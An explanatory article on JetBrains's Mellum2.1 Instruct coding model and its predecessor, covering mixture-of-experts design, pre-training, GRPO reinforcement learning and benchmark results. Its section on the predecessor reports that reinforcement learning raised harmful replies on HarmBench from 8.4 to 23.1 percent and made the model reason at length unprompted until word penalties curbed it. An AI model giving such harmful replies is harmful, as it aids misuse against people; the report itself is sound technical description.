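# Mellum2.1 Instruct, JetBrains's open coding model of November 2026

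## What JetBrains released in November 2026

Mellum2.1 Instruct is a small language model for programming that the software company JetBrains released in late November 2026. It answers directly, without first writing out its reasoning. JetBrains intends it for the simpler steps inside a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. AlternativeTo's *JetBrains releases Mellum2.1 Instruct* (2026), a news report, lists small fixes, commands to run and questions about the code as typical jobs. JetBrains argues that writing out reasoning for such jobs takes time and computing power without improving the answers.

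Anyone can download the model from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The download includes files in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary laptops and desktops. According to AlternativeTo, JetBrains released the model after many requests from people who run models on their own machines and wanted a terser model for moderately hard tasks. JetBrains's October model, Mellum2.1 Thinking, reasons step by step before it answers.

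### JetBrains and the earlier Mellum models

JetBrains makes tools for programmers and is best known for its development environments, editors in which a programmer writes, runs and debugs code. *JetBrains annonce que Mellum2 devient open source*, a news item on the French site Developpez.com, lists IntelliJ IDEA, PyCharm, WebStorm and CLion among them, along with the programming language Kotlin, which the company created in 2011. Through JetBrains's product Air, users can also run Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, coding agents from other companies, in these editors and review their changes there.

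The first Mellum, launched in 2024, had 4 billion parameters and only did code completion. When a programmer types the start of a line, the model suggests the rest. For example, after "for user in" it might suggest "users:". On an undated product page, JetBrains calls this model "proprietary", which was accurate until the company released the weights at the end of April 2025.

Mellum2 followed on 1 June 2026. JetBrains's *Introducing Mellum2* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that the company trained from scratch on natural language and code rather than by enlarging the first Mellum. It came in base, Instruct and Thinking versions. Techzine's *JetBrains releases Mellum2 coding model* reports that JetBrains positions it as a "focal model", a fast, specialised model that does frequent, limited tasks inside a larger system. Neowin's *JetBrains open sources Mellum 2 featuring 12B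 total parameters* applies the term only to the original Mellum, because that model only completed code, and presents Mellum2 as a full coding assistant. JetBrains uses the term more broadly, for a model that may have many skills as long as the surrounding system gives it narrow jobs.

Mellum2.1 Thinking came out on 8 October 2026, according to DoNews' *JetBrains发布Mellum2.1模型，强化智能体编程能力*, and the Instruct model, the second of the pair, followed about seven weeks later. JetBrains released a new version so soon after June because Mellum2 "couldn't work inside a repository at the level we wanted", as the company writes in *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026). (A repository is the folder that holds a software project's files and their history.) JetBrains kept the same network and changed the training that follows the first, general stage.

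### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words or code. For example, the line "total_price = 0" might split into "total", "_price", "=" and "0". To write, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 rounds of computation, unless the model can produce more than one token per round. Mellum2.1 can do this using a multi-token prediction head, an extra layer that predicts one token further ahead.

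The computation in each round uses parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. For example, a formula that estimates the price of a flat as 4,000 times its area plus 20,000 has two parameters, 4,000 and 20,000. Training adjusts both until the estimates are close to real prices. Mellum2.1 has about 12 billion parameters and uses them to estimate which token comes next.

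Mellum2.1 is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain many small sub-networks (the experts) and use only a few of them for each token. A dense network, by contrast, uses all its weights for every token. In each layer, a small component called the router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to those with the highest scores and combines their outputs. *Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct*, a guide from the project that makes vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, lists 64 experts for the Mellum2 family, 8 of which process any one token. The word "while" in a Python file might go to one set of eight and the bracket after it to another. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, and the division of labour that emerges in training seldom matches topics a person would name.

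The model uses 2.5 billion of its 12 billion parameters to compute each token. These active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic each token requires. Memory use depends on all 12 billion, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them must stay in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up about 24 gigabytes. That is too much for most laptops, though compressed versions need far less. According to the vLLM guide, the earlier Instruct model, which is the same size, fits on a single graphics processor.

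### Post-training, and the two ways of answering

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The resulting model writes fluently but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Given "Write a function that reverses a string", it may well continue with another exercise, since exercises tend to come in lists. Post-training covers everything after that stage, and in the Mellum models it has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations and agent runs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers, a program checks them, and training pushes the model towards the answers that pass. For the string exercise, the program could run the model's function on "abc" and check that it returns "cba".

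JetBrains also publishes the model without post-training. *Mellum2 Base*, the description accompanying that download, recommends this version to users who want to do their own fine-tuning and the post-trained versions to everyone else.

An Instruct model and a Thinking model can share one base and differ only in post-training. Suppose a user asks which command lists the files changed since the last commit (a saved state of the project). The Instruct model replies only with `git diff --name-only HEAD`. A Thinking model first writes a reasoning trace, in which it might compare two or three commands and consider whether the user also wants new files. It then gives what may be the same reply. The trace can run to hundreds of tokens, and the user has to wait for them. The wait may be worthwhile for an obscure bug, because the model can use the trace to try an idea and drop it.

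In *Mellum2 Thinking*, the notes published with the model of that name, JetBrains recommended the Thinking model for complex debugging, multi-step planning, mathematics and agentic workflows, and the Instruct model for quick, direct answers. With the November release, the Instruct model is now also meant for work inside agents. AlternativeTo reports that in this work Mellum2.1 Instruct writes about half as many tokens as its Thinking counterpart and does nearly as well. JetBrains still recommends the Thinking model for hard algorithmic and mathematical problems.

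### Coding agents and sub-agents

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent program lets it work on a project by giving it tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to open a file, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

JetBrains made Mellum2.1 Instruct for the steps in a coding agent's work that don't take much thought. For example, to fix a web shop whose invoices show yesterday's date, an agent might search for "invoice_date", open the file it finds, run the existing tests, change one line that handles time zones, and run the tests again. Each step needs at least one call to the agent's model, but only the fourth takes much thought, because it requires finding out what is wrong with the line.

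One way to exploit this is to use two models. A large model plans the repair and hands limited parts of it to a small model acting as a sub-agent, with an instruction such as "run the tests and report which ones fail". The sub-agent reads pages of test output and returns two lines, so the large, expensive model never has to process the rest. A small model can also run the agent alone if the tasks are modest enough. JetBrains describes Mellum2.1 as able to explore a codebase, edit files and check its own changes, skills that both arrangements require.

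### What "open" means here

Mellum2.1 Instruct is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its trained weights and run them. Its permissive Apache 2.0 licence allows people to use the model commercially, modify it and pass on the original or a modified version. Anyone who passes it on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence provides no warranty.

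The model can run where no outside service is available. *Learning Rust gently with Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct and Mini Me (Part 2)* (k33g, 2026) describes how the developer k33g prepared for a train journey, probably without wifi, by improving a tutor for the programming language Rust. The tutor consists of the earlier Instruct model, running locally, and a small agent program called Mini Me. k33g added a tool that searches a folder of documentation by keyword, so the model could look things up offline. A company with confidential source code has a stronger reason to run the model on its own servers, since the code need not be sent outside the company. A supplier also cannot withdraw or alter a copy that someone has already downloaded, whereas JetBrains reminds its customers that agents such as Claude Code come with each provider's own prices and usage limits.

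Anyone can download Mellum2.1's weights and train them further, but the weights alone are not enough to repeat the original training. Their licence does not require JetBrains to release the training data. Some of that data is public, since JetBrains combined open datasets with its own tasks for the reinforcement learning. The technical report that JetBrains published with Mellum2 in June describes the network's design and the data preparation.

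### Fewer parameters than what, and double on which test

Two claims in the one-line summary attached to the AlternativeTo report are misleading on their own: that the model has "fewer parameters" and that it doubles its predecessor's score "on benchmarks".

Mellum2.1 Instruct and the model it replaces each have about 12 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active, and do the same amount of arithmetic per token. Mellum2.1 saves computation only in comparison with rivals, chiefly Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3.5-9B is dense, so it uses all of its roughly 9 billion parameters for every token, more than three times as many as Mellum2.1. But Mellum2.1 has more parameters in total, and at equal precision its weights need about a third more memory. Its speed advantage is also smaller than the difference in active parameters would suggest. AlternativeTo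 puts it at roughly 1.4 times the speed of Qwen3.5-9B on a single request and up to 1.8 times under load.

Mellum2.1 Instruct doubled the earlier Instruct model's score on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues. A model solves an issue if its change to the repository passes the tests, so the new model solved twice as many issues, a large gain in a skill that Mellum2 lacked. Scores on EvalPlus and MultiPL-E, which test writing short functions, could not have doubled because the maximum is 100 and the earlier model already scored 78.4 and 67.1 respectively, according to the vLLM guide. Doubling could mean a rise from 5 percent to 10 or from 40 to 80, so it doesn't establish the actual score on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-9B still scores higher than Mellum2.1 Instruct on that benchmark.

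## The Mellum2 network that the new model reuses

Mellum2.1 Instruct reuses the pre-trained Mellum2 network, so its size, memory needs and first 10.65 trillion tokens of training come from Mellum2. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) explains how JetBrains designed and trained the network.

### Attention

The network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a list of 2,304 numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through 28 layers. Each layer computes corrections and adds them to the vector. The network then uses the final vector to score all 98,304 tokens in its vocabulary as candidates for the next token.

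When the model reads the Python line `return total / count`, the vector for `count` at first depends only on the token itself. Attention, the first half of each layer, adds information from earlier tokens about what `count` refers to in this file.

To do this, the layer computes a query from the vector for "count". It also has a key and a value for every token so far. Queries, keys and values are all vectors of 128 numbers. The layer scores each key by multiplying it with the query number by number and adding up the products. If the vectors had only two numbers each, the query (2, 1) would give the key (3, 0) a score of 6 and the key (0, 1) a score of 1. The layer converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them as weights to average the values. If `count = len(items)` appears earlier in the code and a key from that line matches the query well, the matching value makes up most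 of the average, and the vector for "count" then carries the information that `count` is a length.

Each layer does this with 32 different queries at once, and each parallel computation is called a head. One head might connect variables to their definitions, and another might connect closing brackets to opening ones. In the original transformer design, every head has its own keys and values. Mellum2 uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values, so its 32 heads need only 4 sets.

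Three of every four layers also limit attention to a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, so at token 5,000 they reach back only to about token 3,977. The remaining seven layers use full attention, which covers the whole text, so a function definition 20,000 tokens back can still influence the answer.

### The router and the experts

After attention, the layer sends the vector to its experts. The router multiplies the vector by a matrix, a table of 2,304 by 64 numbers, to get one score for each of the 64 experts. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and keeps the eight largest. The layer then rescales these eight so that they add up to 1 again, according to Hugging Face's *Mellum* (2026), the documentation for running the model with the Transformers library.

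For example, the eight largest shares might be 0.15, 0.10, 0.07, 0.05, 0.04, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. They add up to 0.50, so the layer doubles each one. The top expert gets a weight of 0.30 and the eighth gets 0.04.

Each expert is a small network with three matrices. Two of the matrices each turn the token's 2,304 numbers into 896. The expert passes one set of 896 through a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero, then multiplies the results by the other set, number by number, so the first set controls how much each number in the second contributes. The third matrix turns the 896 products back into 2,304 numbers. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight, adds up the eight results and adds the sum to the token's vector. It doesn't run the other 56 experts. The next layer repeats the process with its own attention, router and experts.

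During training, a router may start sending most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get the most training, which leads the router to send them even more tokens. To counter this, JetBrains added a small penalty for uneven use. Kojic and colleagues also considered a newer method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that needs no penalty and did as well or slightly better in short runs. They kept the penalty so that Mellum2 would match the structure of Qwen3-MoE, Alibaba's mixture-of-experts design, which the major open-source serving programs could already run.

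### Where the 12 billion parameters are

The published dimensions give the size of the network. In each layer, the matrix that produces the queries has 2,304 × 4,096 parameters, because 32 heads of 128 numbers make 4,096. The matrix that converts the output of attention back to 2,304 numbers is the same size. The key and value matrices have only 2,304 × 512 parameters each, because there are 4 sets of 128 numbers instead of 32.

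| Part | Calculation | All parameters (billions) | Active for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28 × (2 × 2,304 × 4,096 + 2 × 2,304 × 512) | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Routers | 28 × 2,304 × 64 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Experts | 28 × 64 × 3 × 2,304 × 896 (active: 8 instead of 64) | 11.098 | 1.387 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2 × 98,304 × 2,304 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| Sum | | 12.150 | 2.439 |

Mellum2 has two vocabulary tables, one to turn tokens into vectors and the other to turn the final vector into scores. The sum leaves out the multi-token prediction head and about 0.1 million parameters that keep the vectors at a steady scale. If the head has the same structure as the other 28 layers, including it brings the active parameters to 2.51 billion, close to the 2.5 billion that JetBrains gives.

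The experts account for 91 percent of all parameters but only 57 percent of the active ones. Adding experts would therefore make the model take up more memory but require almost no extra arithmetic per token.

The description JetBrains published with the base model also lists an "intermediate size" of 7,168, which can confuse anyone repeating this calculation. That figure would be the width of an ordinary dense layer, which Mellum2 doesn't have. It equals the combined width of the eight active experts (8 × 896).

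### Memory for keys and values

The model uses the keys and values of earlier tokens to process each new token. The serving program stores them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each one. The cache grows with the length of the text, and every request needs its own.

For one token in one layer, Mellum2 stores 4 keys and 4 values of 128 numbers each, or 1,024 numbers. In a 16-bit format, each number takes 2 bytes, which makes 2,048 bytes. The longest text that Mellum2 accepts has 131,072 tokens, and at that length the cache needs:

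- **Full attention:** 7 layers × 131,072 tokens × 2,048 bytes = 1.88 GB.
- **Sliding window:** 21 layers × 1,024 tokens × 2,048 bytes = 0.04 GB.

The total is about 1.9 GB. With full attention in all 28 layers it would be 7.5 GB. If each of the 32 query heads also had its own keys and values, it would be 60 GB, more than twice the size of the model's weights.

The window saves memory only if the serving program discards keys and values once they fall outside it, and the amount saved depends on the length of the text. A request of 1,000 tokens fits inside the window, so nothing is saved. When a coding agent has read several files and a few pages of test output, its text is much longer than the window.

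### Why JetBrains chose this design

JetBrains planned to run Mellum2 in its development environments, where programmers expect suggestions almost at once. It therefore looked for the best network that could run at least as fast as Qwen2.5-7B, an older dense model from Alibaba, on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor.

Kojic and colleagues first tried dense networks with 24 to 40 layers and hidden sizes (the length of each token's vector) from 2,304 to 4,096. None consistently scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B while matching its speed. Deep networks were slow because each layer can't start until the one before it finishes. Wide networks with fewer layers ran faster but didn't consistently score higher than Qwen2.5-7B.

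JetBrains also tried multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method of compressing keys and values. At the target speed, it allowed a model of about 5.5 billion parameters, but the gain in quality didn't justify the more complicated training. Stronger compression might have worked better, but at the time the serving program vLLM supported only one setting, which compressed too little to help much in a model this small.

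Using a mixture of experts allowed the network to be much larger at the same speed. Kojic and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and shrank it in proportion until it fit on one H100. They chose 64 experts per layer because more would not fit in memory.

They then varied how many experts process each token. Using 2 experts instead of 8 reduced latency, the time a request takes, by a factor of about 1.5. By the calculation above, it would also reduce the active parameters from about 2.4 billion to 1.4 billion. But quality was substantially worse, in line with earlier research suggesting that using very few experts per token can hurt small models. With 8 active experts, a network of up to about 15 billion parameters could still match the latency of Qwen2.5-7B, so Mellum2 is somewhat smaller than the latency target allowed.

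The number of key-value heads, the shared sets of keys and values, hardly affects the speed of a single request, because its cache is small, but Kojic and colleagues found that it affects throughput on a busy server more than anything else. To write one more token for each of 100 users, the server can read the shared weights once for the whole group, while it has to read 100 separate caches. Eight key-value heads reduced throughput significantly, and two gave insufficient quality on the benchmarks, so JetBrains chose four. The first Mellum, with 4 billion parameters and 8 key-value heads, has roughly the same throughput as Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly twice as large but has only 4 key-value heads.

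A sliding window of 1,024 tokens gave better quality than one of 512. With either window, the mixture-of-experts networks had about the same latency as Qwen2.5-7B, even on inputs twice as long. JetBrains also tested an additional expert that processes every token, and a mix of dense and mixture-of-experts layers. Both slowed the network down without a matching gain in quality. JetBrains chose the sizes 2,304 and 896 because both are multiples of 128, which graphics processors handle most efficiently. Other sizes can make a computation take up to twice as long.

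JetBrains also rejected the design that Alibaba later used for the Qwen3.5 models, including Mellum2.1's main rival, Qwen3.5-9B. In that design, every fourth layer uses full attention. The others use Gated DeltaNet, which condenses the text so far into a fixed-size store, so their memory use doesn't grow with the text. Every version of this design that Kojic and colleagues tested was substantially slower on short inputs and outputs, partly because serving programs' code for it was less optimised.

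JetBrains gave short requests priority because it expected Mellum2 to work mostly inside an editor, handling one request at a time. It also notes that the rejected design is very attractive for long texts and many simultaneous requests. Mellum2.1 is meant mainly for coding agents, which produce much longer texts than code completion does, so the tests don't show which design is better for the new model's work. JetBrains intends to try the rejected design again.

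### Pre-training on 10.65 trillion tokens

JetBrains divided pre-training into three phases, with mostly web text at the start and more code and mathematics later.

| Phase | Tokens (trillions) | Web and general knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.79 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 23% | 59% | 18% |

JetBrains chose this order because of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. It raised the rate quickly at the start, held it constant through the first two phases and lowered it steadily to zero in the third. Kojic and colleagues consider the model most sensitive to data quality while the rate is falling, so they saved their best data for the third phase.

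About 3.6 trillion of the tokens used over the three phases were code, roughly a third of the total. Good code is scarce, so JetBrains used some of it repeatedly. Its collection of source files from public repositories with permissive licences went through training three times and supplied about 958 billion tokens. The rest included web pages containing code and a large amount of synthetic material, such as explanations of programs, code reviews and translations between programming languages. JetBrains repeated no dataset more than four times, because it found that further repetition didn't help.

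The training also prepared the model for code completion, where the cursor is often in the middle of a file. JetBrains cut some documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, and trained the model to write the middle from the other two parts. For example, given `def area(w, h):` before the gap and `print(area(2, 3))` after it, the model should fill in `return w * h`. JetBrains did this with half of all documents in the first phase, a tenth in the second and half of the source files in the third.

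JetBrains chose Muon as the optimiser, the procedure that turns the model's prediction errors into changes to its weights. Muon evens out the changes to each weight matrix so that a few strong patterns don't dominate the weaker ones. In a trial with a dense 7-billion-parameter model and 105 billion tokens, the error on unseen text was about 2.5 percent lower with Muon than with AdamW, a widely used optimiser.

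JetBrains began the full training run on 256 H200 graphics processors and switched to 128 about halfway through. Two early disturbances in the error curve came from sequences with very little variety, such as a single token repeated thousands of times, so JetBrains removed sequences with fewer than 82 different tokens. Some long documents also contained identical stretches, which caused 16 small dips in the error curve in each phase. JetBrains discovered this too late to fix it easily. Kojic and colleagues found no measurable harm from the dips and left the duplicates in.

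### Extending the context window to 128K

Up to this point, the model had trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, which might hold 800 lines of code. An agent working in a large project can easily need more, so JetBrains added a training stage that extended the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, to 131,072 tokens (128K).

The difficulty comes from how the network represents positions. It rotates the numbers in each query and key, two at a time, by angles that grow with the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are. The pairs of numbers rotate at different speeds, and over 8,192 tokens the slowest pairs complete only a small part of a turn. At 100,000 tokens, they reach angles that did not occur in training, and attention becomes unreliable.

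YaRN, an existing method for extending the context window, slows the rotations that encode token positions so that long distances produce angles within the range used in training. JetBrains applied it only to the seven layers with full attention. The other layers compare only tokens within a limited attention window, so their angles were already in that range.

Kojic and colleagues compared this approach with two alternatives on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts. At 64K tokens, the selective use of YaRN scored 0.64 out of 1. Slowing the rotation in all layers by the same rule scored 0.52, and leaving it unchanged scored 0.33. JetBrains extended only the selective version to the final length of 128K, so the three methods were not compared at that length.

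These scores understate the model's ability because of the format of the questions. Early in this stage, the model scored about zero on RULER's question-answering tasks but did normally on the others. Because it had not been post-trained, it tended to write more questions instead of answers, and the scoring program marked these replies wrong. JetBrains chose not to train on similar questions, since that would have raised the score without necessarily improving the skill. The results are good evidence that the selective method beats the alternatives, but much weaker evidence of how well Mellum2 handles long texts.

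The extension needed little training compared with the main run. After about 30 billion tokens, the RULER scores were within about one percentage point of their final values. JetBrains continued to 117 billion because the routers were still adjusting to long texts and spreading the work more evenly among the experts. The data included recorded agent runs and completion exercises in which related files from the same repository came before the file with the gap to fill. JetBrains tried adding the long-document collection from OLMo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, but this lowered the scores by 2 to 3 points.

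### How good the base model is

Kojic and colleagues compared the pre-trained model with four dense models of 4 or 7 billion parameters on 18 benchmarks. The table shows the scores on ten of those benchmarks, in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | Mellum2 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions | 59.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 34.5 |
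| MMLU | Easier multiple-choice questions | 70.9 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 74.9 | 71.3 | 80.2 | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicting a function's output | 43.9 | 43.5 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 36.6 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 62.4 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 63.6 | 50.6 |
| HumanEval | Python functions from descriptions | 41.5 | 57.3 | 50.0 | 55.5 | 45.1 |
| MultiPL-E | Functions in seven other languages | 21.0 | 26.0 | 12.1 | 19.2 | 10.0 |
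| GSM8K | School mathematics | 81.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 81.9 | 73.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 10.0 | 27.7 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 18.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 31.3 | 36.9 | 41.4 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Mellum2's best result is on MMLU-Pro, where it is almost 7 points ahead of the next model. It also does well on BBH and is narrowly ahead at predicting what a function returns. But it comes last by a wide margin on MATH, and it also comes last on HumanEval, which is surprising for a model trained on so much code.

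Kojic and colleagues describe Mellum2 as exceeding dense 7-billion-parameter models on tests including GSM8K and MBPP. Their figures support this only for OLMo-3-7B, since Qwen2.5-7B scores slightly higher than Mellum2 on those two tests.

Mellum2 compares even less well with Qwen3-4B, which has a third as many parameters in total but scores higher on 12 of the 18 benchmarks and ties on one. Mellum2 does need less arithmetic, because Qwen3-4B uses all 4 billion of its parameters for every token. Before post-training, Mellum2 was hard to recommend for a machine with little memory. It made more sense on a server with enough memory for all the experts, where less arithmetic per token can mean faster answers.

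The model's low MATH score is hard to explain. The model solves 82 percent of the school problems, about as many as Qwen3-4B, but only 10 percent of the competition problems, where Qwen3-4B solves 28 percent. The answer format may have lowered the score, as it did on RULER, but Kojic and colleagues don't discuss the result.

JetBrains singles out HumanEval as an area for improvement and reports a significant gain after post-training. On EvalPlus, which consists of stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP, the base model averages 49.3 and the first Instruct model averages 78.4.

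## Mellum2 Instruct, the predecessor, and its skill and safety results

JetBrains made Mellum2 Instruct, the model that Mellum2.1 Instruct replaces, by fine-tuning the base network on about 47 billion tokens of example conversations and then running 500 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning made the model much better at using tools and moderately better at mathematics and competitive programming. It also raised the share of harmful replies on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 8.4 to 23.1 percent.

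### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of conversations, and the model is trained only on its predictions of the assistant's messages. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list, the assistant replies with code, the user complains that the list has lost its order, and the assistant corrects the code. The model reads all four messages, but training adjusts the weights according to how well it predicted the two replies, because JetBrains wants it to write the assistant's messages rather than the user's.

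Kojic and colleagues used the same collection for the Instruct and Thinking models. They deleted all reasoning traces for the Instruct model, leaving only direct answers. They kept the traces for the Thinking model and counted only the last reply of each conversation.

The collection covers general conversation, single coding tasks, recorded runs of coding agents, and tool use, which includes running commands, searching, and asking the user to clarify a request. Some examples show how to recover when a tool returns an error. JetBrains added a safety portion, made up of refusals and safe replies, to reduce harmful answers without making the model less helpful with ordinary code.

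In early runs, Mellum2 Instruct consistently identified itself as an assistant developed by Google, although JetBrains had used no Google models to generate training data. JetBrains corrected this by training it on a small set of dialogues, repeated three times, in which the assistant calls itself Mellum2.

JetBrains packed the conversations into 119,334 sequences of 131,072 tokens each for efficiency. Three passes over these 15.6 billion tokens give the total of 47 billion. The learning rate peaked at a tenth of its pre-training value, which limits how much of the earlier learning the new examples can overwrite.

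### Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check

Training a model only to imitate good answers gives it no feedback on whether its own answers work. In reinforcement learning, each answer the model produces gets a score, called a reward.

Rewards are often based on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and its predictions serve as rewards. Kojic and colleagues decided against this because errors in the second model could obscure the useful signal. Instead, they collected about 260,000 tasks in six domains, with answers that a program can check.

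| Domain | Prompts | Share | Example of a task | How the program checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60,000 | 23% | Solve a problem, in some cases with a calculator or Python | Compares the final answer with the correct one |
| Code | 57,500 | 22% | Repair a program, given its error message | Runs tests |
| Instruction following | 49,500 | 19% | Reply in a prescribed data format | Checks the format |
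| Agentic tool use | 36,000 | 14% | Update a calendar and a customer record | Compares the resulting records with the correct ones |
| Reasoning | 35,000 | 13% | Solve a logic puzzle | Applies the rules of that puzzle |
| Knowledge | 22,500 | 9% | Answer a multiple-choice question on physics | Compares the chosen option with the correct one |

JetBrains wrote some of the coding tasks itself, in twelve languages including Python and Kotlin. The reward for these tasks is the fraction of tests the program passes. JetBrains limited the number of multiple-choice questions because too many made the model worse at following instructions.

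The system that computes the rewards gives zero to an answer it can't score, but if the checking service is temporarily down, it tries again. Without the retry, a server fault could train the model away from a correct answer.

Each of the 500 steps used 256 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. That makes about two million answers to 128,000 prompts, so the model trained on at most half of the collection.

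### How rewards change the model

JetBrains used a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The model writes 16 answers, and each one gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of the other 15:

advantage = own reward − (sum of the other 15 rewards ÷ 15)

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years. Four of the 16 answers pass the tests and get 1. The other 12 wrongly classify 1900 as a leap year and get 0.

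- **A passing answer:** three of the other 15 pass, so their mean is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2, and the advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- **A failing answer:** four of the other 15 pass, so their mean is 4 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.27, and the advantage is 0 − 0.27 = −0.27.

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the four passing answers and lowers it for those in the twelve failing ones. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even though most of a failing function may be fine. For lines that appear in both kinds of answer, these increases and decreases largely cancel out. The line that handles 1900 appears only in passing answers, so training always raises its probability.

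An answer with the rarer outcome has more influence. If only one of 16 answers passes, its advantage is 1 and each failure's is about −0.07. If 15 pass, the one failure has an advantage of −1.

When all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, no answer is better than the others, so each advantage is 0 (1 − 1 or 0 − 0) and the prompt contributes nothing to training. The method therefore depends on tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. JetBrains had the model answer about 1.5 times as many prompts as it needed and discarded those whose 16 answers all earned the same reward.

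The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always solves or almost always fails, because their rewards vary little. JetBrains left this division out, as other developers had before.

The rule also limits how far a training step can push any one token's probability, and it allows larger increases than decreases. The upward push in a good answer stops once the probability has grown by 28 percent, and the downward push in a bad answer stops once it has fallen by 20 percent. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.10, the upward push stops at 0.128 and the downward push at 0.08.

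Many versions of this method also penalise the model for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started as. JetBrains set that penalty to zero, as did the developers of several other recent open models. Without the penalty, the model can change more freely to increase its reward, but nothing in the training rule protects habits that the tasks don't test, such as refusing harmful requests.

### When two copies of the network disagree

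JetBrains split its GPUs into two groups, each running its own copy of the network. One group generated answers with vLLM, and the other computed weight updates with different software. The two copies sometimes assign different probabilities to the same token, even when their weights are identical.

The main cause is the router's choice of eight experts in each layer. If the eighth and ninth experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can make one copy use the eighth and the other the ninth. The two copies then compute different results from that layer onward. A dense network doesn't select experts, so it avoids this particular problem.

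The disagreement matters because GRPO changes the training copy's probabilities using answers that the other copy wrote. A few tokens to which the two copies give very different probabilities could dominate a whole step. For each token, JetBrains therefore divides the training copy's probability by the writing copy's. The token is weighted by this ratio if it is between 0.5 and 5, and ignored otherwise.

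Suppose the copy that wrote the answer gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the training copy gives it 0.09, the ratio is 0.9 and the token counts almost fully. If the training copy gives it 0.04 or 0.60, the ratio is 0.4 or 6, and the filter, called IcePop, discards the token entirely rather than capping its influence. Kojic and colleagues consider discarding safer when the gap comes from a different choice of expert, since the gap is then unrelated to the quality of the answer.

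### How the model began to reason aloud

During an early reinforcement learning run, the Instruct model began writing out its reasoning, although it had been fine-tuned only on direct answers. The reasoning appeared in the answer itself, without the markers that the Thinking model places around its reasoning, so a program could not easily hide or remove it. One maths answer included the sentence "Wait, let me check online or think again."

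The rewards probably caused this. A correct final answer to a maths problem earned a reward of 1, however long the text before it. Working through a problem in writing makes a correct answer more likely, so answers with more written reasoning would have received positive advantages more often, and training would have made such reasoning more common. JetBrains already reduced the reward for answers close to the length limit, but that limit was 16,384 tokens for the whole exchange, which left plenty of room for written reasoning.

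JetBrains responded by penalizing words that typically mark this kind of reasoning, such as "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me think". The reward for a correct answer shrank in three tiers as the number of these words increased. The penalty did not apply to tasks in which such words belong in the answer.

Near the end of training, the average maths answer contained 7.3 of these words in a run without the penalty and 0.6 in the run that produced the released model. The rates per 1,000 characters were 0.75 and 0.21, which suggests that the average answer was nearly 10,000 characters long in the first run and about 3,000 in the second.

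Counting words is an indirect way to measure reasoning, because a model can work through a problem step by step without writing "wait". The average maths answer was still around 3,000 characters long, which left room for a good deal of working. Kojic and colleagues don't report how accurate the model was without the penalty, so the effect of the shorter answers on accuracy is unknown.

### What the model gained

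JetBrains tested the model before and after reinforcement learning, so the results show what each stage contributed. The table also includes Qwen3.5-9B, which answered directly too. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming | 30.9 | 37.2 | 63.7 |
| EvalPlus | Short Python functions | 76.2 | 78.4 | 71.8 |
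| MultiPL-E | Functions in seven other languages | 64.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| BFCL v3 | Calling tools over several turns | 43.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| BFCL v4 | Broader tool use, including web search | 31.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 29.9 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
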